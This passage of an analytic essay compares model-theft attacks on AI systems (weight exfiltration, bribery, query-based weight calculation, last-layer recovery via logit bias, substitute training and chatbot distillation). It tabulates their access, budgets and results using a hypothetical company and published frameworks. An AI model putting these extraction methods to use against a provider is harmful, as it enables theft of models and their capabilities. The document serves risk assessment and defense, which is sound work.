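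An evaluator worried about criminals should therefore usually prioritize the weights, while one worried about a rival state with its own AI industry may have to prioritize the insights. RAND's framework doesn't set that priority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't assess how much damage the theft of a particular insight would do, and they expect each company to decide which insights need protection. If Larkspur never classifies its new training method as sensitive, the engineer can explain it to the competitor without breaching any of the levels.

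## Comparing attacks measured under different threat models

Suppose Larkspur hires two firms to test its chatbot. One plays an intruder who already controls the server and reports an 80 percent chance of copying the weights before anyone notices. The other plays a paying customer, trains an imitation on the chatbot's replies, and reports that the imitation scores 3 points higher on banking questions than the best model the firm could have built for the same money without those replies. Larkspur can afford to fix only one of these problems, and it can't tell from the two results which is worse.

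Larkspur needs more assumptions to compare the two attacks. Suppose the full weights would give a thief a 40-point advantage, an outsider has a 5 percent chance of taking over the server, and the imitation works every time. The break-in's average gain is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 40, or 1.6 points, compared with 3 points for the imitation. Neither firm measured the chance of taking over the server, and if it is 10 percent, the break-in's average gain rises to 3.2 points, which is more than the imitation's.

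Published results have similar gaps. A RAND score is the chance of completing one useful step. Brown and colleagues start counting days only once the attacker controls the server. The number of queries measures the attacker's effort but doesn't show whether the attacker got anything useful. Percentage agreement depends on the test inputs, and a benchmark gain depends on the benchmark and the no-target baseline.

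Comparing attacks can mislead even when they are measured in the same unit. Researchers who calculate weights from a model's replies often report queries per parameter, and the 2020 attack on ReLU networks needed about 30. An attacker who trains an imitation of a 21-million-parameter image classifier with 45,000 queries needs only 0.002. The imitation takes 14,000 times fewer queries per parameter, but it is a rough copy, while the 2020 attack recovered almost exactly the same function as the original network.

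*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI for the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes results in its field as "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods. The comment is about defenses against misleading inputs and corrupted training data, but it also applies to model theft.

### Changing one assumption at a time

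In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measured how much such assumptions matter by varying five factors in attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The smallest, SimpleNet, has about 5 million parameters and is 91.76 percent accurate. The other two are ResNet-34 models with about 21 million parameters each. One was trained from scratch and is 93.61 percent accurate. The other used transfer learning, starting from weights already trained on ImageNet, and is 97.14 percent accurate.

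The attacker saw only the targets' labels. Three substitute designs, three sets of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries gave 180 combinations for each target. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself, the similar CINIC-10 collection, or the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table gives one comparison for each factor.

| Factor | Comparison | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Target's accuracy | Targets with 91.76%, 93.61% and 97.14% accuracy, each copied with its own design and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images | 90.61%, 93.50% and 96.84% |
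| Substitute's design | ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-34, copying the most accurate target | 82.68% and 81.79% with 1,000 queries; 95.44% and 96.84% with 45,000 |
| Transfer learning | SimpleNet trained from scratch on 45,000 generated images, copying the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and the one with transfer learning | 68.34% and 51.01% |
| Attacker's data | 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and the generator | 93.40%, 89.64% and 77.28% |
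| Choice of queries | 10,000 generated images, chosen at random or for how much they should teach the substitute | 73.40% and 78.55% |

Copies of more accurate targets strongly tend to have higher fidelity, a link that earlier papers had overlooked. Oliynyk and colleagues treat the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, but fidelity can exceed it, because a perfect copy of a bad classifier would still have 100 percent fidelity. In their results, one substitute agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95 percent of the test images, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy. An earlier attack that they list reached 94.09 percent fidelity against a target with 93.70 percent accuracy. Still, an attack tested on a very accurate target will usually look better than the same attack tested on a weaker one.

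Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that attackers choose a substitute model whose design suits their data. They think earlier papers, most of which advised using a substitute at least as complex as the target, overstated the importance of the target's design. With 1,000 queries, a SimpleNet substitute matched the SimpleNet target on only 50.39 percent of images, while ResNet-18 matched it on 81.31 percent. But the ResNet substitutes started from ImageNet weights and SimpleNet didn't, so much of the gap may come from pretraining.

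That training also makes accuracy a poor measure of what an attacker took. After learning from SimpleNet's labels for 45,000 images, a ResNet-34 substitute was 96.29 percent accurate, 4.5 points better than SimpleNet. The extra accuracy can't have been copied from SimpleNet, and most of it probably came from ImageNet.

Transfer learning helps explain why two studies disagree. An earlier paper found that targets trained from scratch are harder to steal, but all its substitutes used transfer learning. Oliynyk and colleagues found that these targets are easier to steal when the substitutes are also trained from scratch. The difference was 17 points with generated images but only about 1 point with CIFAR-10 images.

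They also found that attackers used images similar to the target's in only 18 percent of the papers they reviewed, although such images are easy to collect. In 49 percent, attackers used unrelated images.

The choice of test images can reverse the ranking of two copies. When attackers used images from their own collections to test their copies of the ResNet-34 that had been trained from scratch, the copy trained on CINIC-10 had 77.88 percent fidelity and the one trained on generated images had 92.94 percent. On CIFAR-10's test images, the scores were 89.64 and 77.28 percent, respectively. If two papers had each reported the attacker's own measurement, the copy trained on generated images would have appeared 15 points better, despite scoring lower on CIFAR-10.

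Oliynyk and colleagues also considered the importance of large query budgets overstated. Attackers without real images had usually sent millions of queries, but by selecting carefully from the generated images, the new attack achieved more than 75 percent fidelity to all three targets with only 10,000. More queries can still help. Two earlier label-only attacks that used 8 million queries produced copies with 84.51 and 87.93 percent accuracy, compared with 78.52 percent for the new attack at 45,000. Oliynyk and colleagues call their attack "data-free", but it relied on Stable Diffusion, which had learned from a huge number of real images.

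Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only when they have similar query budgets, the same type of data and the same target outputs. This helps but leaves out other differences. In the group with CIFAR-10 images, label-only outputs and fewer than 10,000 queries, an earlier attack reached 59.90 percent fidelity with 8,000 queries, and theirs reached 89.20 percent with 5,000. Some of that gap could come from the ImageNet weights, which the grouping does not account for. They left transferability out of the comparison because there is no agreed way to measure it.

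### How NIST, MITRE and Cisco classify the attacks

Security organizations have tried to give these attacks standard names, but they define the names differently.

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST define model extraction as using queries to learn about a model's architecture and parameters. Their guide covers attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data, so it mostly excludes intruders who copy a weight file as they would any other file. They also list DeepSteal under extraction, even though it reads bits from memory and doesn't use the model's answers.

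The NIST guide uses "functionally equivalent" for a copy that "achieves similar performance at the prediction task", which is much looser than Jagielski and colleagues' definition. The guide also credits them with showing that extracting such copies is NP-hard, but they proved this for checking equivalence, not for extraction.

*Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), or ATLAS, is a catalog of attacks kept by the American nonprofit MITRE. It lists theft through a break-in as "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" and, separately, training a working copy on the model's outputs as "Extract AI Model". The second definition fits distillation well but doesn't fit attacks that calculate the weights. PromptRiskDB's *Extract AI Model*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry, gives as an example the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

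The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. One of its 19 goals, "Model Theft / Extraction", includes reconstructing sensitive data, which yields information about the training data rather than the model. Stealing a password comes under a different goal, "Privilege Compromise", even if the thief wants the password only to reach the weights. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one technique often serves several goals.

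| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | Mostly out of scope | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Model Theft / Extraction, with no entry for copying a file |
| Calculating weights from replies | Model extraction | No close match in Extract AI Model | Weight Reconstruction |
| Training on replies | Model extraction, by learning methods | Extract AI Model | Probably API Query Stealing |

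An attack's category doesn't show how likely the attack is, what it costs or how good the copy is. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* describes a thief who has stolen a model, whether by taking its weights or by training an imitation, as having "unlimited use of that service" without paying its owner. That is nearly true of someone who has the weights, but someone who has trained a poor imitation of Claude can use only the imitation.

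ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that the label reflects the evidence that a technique is in use, and that "Feasible" means it has worked in research. Both "Extract AI Model" and "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" have the highest label, "Realized". The label would be the same whether distillation had raised a student's score by 1 point or by 50, so it does not show that attackers have extracted complete chatbots through an API.

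A technique's name does not show whether the attacker had permission. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation, although the training can be identical.

### A common record for each result

Researchers could make their results easier to compare by reporting the same seven facts about each attack: the access it assumes, what the attacker already knows, the target, the budget, the success test, the chance of detection, and what it would still take to get a usable capability. The next two tables list these facts for one attack under each main criterion. The first gives the starting conditions.

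| Attack | Access | Prior knowledge | Target | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee (OC3) | None, or an insider's | Not specified | Average technology company at SL1 | Up to $1 million, several months |
| Copying compressed weights through text replies | Control of the server and 200,000 accounts | Little, because the server holds the model | Model with 1.8 trillion weights | 187.5 days |
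| Recovering a last layer | Paid API with log probabilities and logit bias | None of the weights | OpenAI's ada | $4 |
| Calculating all the weights | Any numbers as input, 64-bit output | Architecture | ReLU network with 100,480 parameters | 3 million queries |
| Training a substitute classifier | Labels only | 45,000 similar images and ImageNet weights | ResNet-34 trained from scratch | 45,000 queries |
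| Distilling a chatbot (February 2026 campaigns) | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts | The companies' own language models | Claude | Over 16 million exchanges |
| Using a model without permission (April 2026) | API key obtained through a contractor | Details of Anthropic's past practices | Mythos Preview | A handful of people, about two weeks |

The second table gives the results. Its last row assumes that the two published accounts of unauthorized access to Mythos describe the same incident.

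| Attack | Success test and result | Chance of detection | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee | Direct help toward the weights: 60 to 80% chance | Not given separately | The rest of the theft |
| Copying compressed weights | Whole file out undetected: 83% chance | 0.1% a day, which is an assumption | Retraining, and computers to run the model |
| Recovering a last layer | Error of 0.0005, after matching to the true layer | Not measured | Nearly the whole model |
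| Calculating all the weights | Output error of at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ | Not measured | Almost none, but the network is tiny |
| Training a substitute classifier | 89.64% fidelity on 10,000 images | Not measured | Almost none |
| Distilling a chatbot | At least 10,000 transcripts and a real gain: gain not published | Anthropic caught these campaigns; others may have escaped | Chips and training |
| Using a model without permission | Working access: achieved | Cut off after an outside tip | None while access lasted |

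The record shows that the $4 attack isn't a bargain, because the attacker would still need almost the entire model. It also shows how little researchers know about detection, since the only numerical estimate is an assumption. Distillation also leaves the attacker with a large expense, because at the scale of the campaigns against Claude it still requires advanced chips, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*.

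An evaluator can't estimate a company's total risk by adding up the rows, because one attack can affect another. Wang and Luan point out that extracting a model can help an attacker recover its training data. They also cite evidence that planting a backdoor in a model can make later extraction less effective.

### The same attacks for three attackers

The record still isn't enough to determine which attack is worst, because that depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose three attackers consider using these methods against Larkspur. A rival company wants to sell its own chatbot openly for years and could lose everything in a lawsuit. A criminal group wants money within weeks. A state wants a lasting capability that nobody knows it has, and it can spend a lot to get it.

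The table ranks the attacks from most useful (1) to least useful (7), based on each attack's potential benefit, likelihood of success and cost. The ranking is an illustration that rests on judgment, and no study has measured it.

| Attack on Larkspur | Rival company | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling the chatbot | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Training a substitute for the fraud classifier | 2 | 3 | 5 |
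| Copying the weights | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Bribing an employee | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Using the chatbot without permission | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Recovering the last layer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Calculating all the weights from replies | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Distillation suits the rival because it takes only a customer account to start and yields a product the rival can keep improving. The criminals would rather steal a key, which they can sell the same day, than spend months on training. Stealing the weights suits the state because it can wait and has the resources for a break-in, and it would lose the use of a stolen key as soon as Larkspur noticed.

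The value of bribery also depends on the attacker, but for a different reason. For the state, bribery is mainly a way to reach the weights. The criminals could profit from a bribed employee's password even if it never led them to the weights, so a test that counts only progress toward the weights would underestimate bribery's value to them.

The last two rows stay the same because neither method yet produces a working chatbot. Calculating all the weights ranks last even though it came closest to a perfect copy in the experiments.

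The order also assumes that the attackers act alone. If the state offered the criminals $5 million for the weights, copying them could become the criminals' first choice. A ranking based on what criminals usually want would then be wrong.

### Reducing harm to one number

An evaluator could try to avoid all these separate rankings by calculating the capability gained per unit of cost:

(chance of success × gain over the no-target baseline) / attacker's cost

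Suppose that in Larkspur's two tests, the imitation costs $100,000 and the break-in costs $1 million. If the break-in has a 5 percent chance of taking over the server, it yields 0.16 points per $100,000. The imitation yields 3 points for the same amount, so it looks almost 19 times worse per dollar.

This measure is useful because it excludes capability the attacker could have had anyway and draws attention to cheap attacks, which more people can attempt. To use it, evaluators must also state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. A company with a limited security budget has to compare unlike attacks, and a rough calculation that others can check is a better basis for doing so than an unexplained preference.

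But an average can obscure a small chance of severe harm. The break-in averages 1.6 points because it yields either 40 or nothing. If a model needs a 40-point gain before it can help someone do serious damage, the imitation never becomes dangerous, yet it has the higher score. Dividing by the attacker's cost makes the score more misleading. A state that spent $1 billion and was certain to get the weights would score only 0.004 points per $100,000, even though the theft would be as harmful as a cheaper one.

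The evaluator could measure expected damage instead of the attacker's cost. Suppose the imitation is certain to cost Larkspur $1 million in lost business, while the break-in has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million in both cases, but only the break-in could destroy the company. The estimate for the break-in is also much less reliable. Its expected damage would be $10 million if the true chance were 1 in 100 and $100,000 if it were 1 in 10,000, and RAND's lowest score covers all three probabilities.

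Vassilev and colleagues define risk by how far an attack threatens a system and how severe the result would be. They don't say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the situation. For defenses, they recommend plotting several properties together. If one defense is better on one property and worse on another, neither is better overall.

Larkspur could do the same by reporting both the expected damage and the chance of losing more than it could survive, say $100 million. The imitation has no chance of causing a loss that large, and the break-in has a 1-in-1,000 chance. If Larkspur accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a loss, it should secure the server first, even though the two attacks have the same expected damage. However, that limit protects only Larkspur. If the stolen model could help someone build a weapon, most of the people at risk would have had no say in setting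 the limit.
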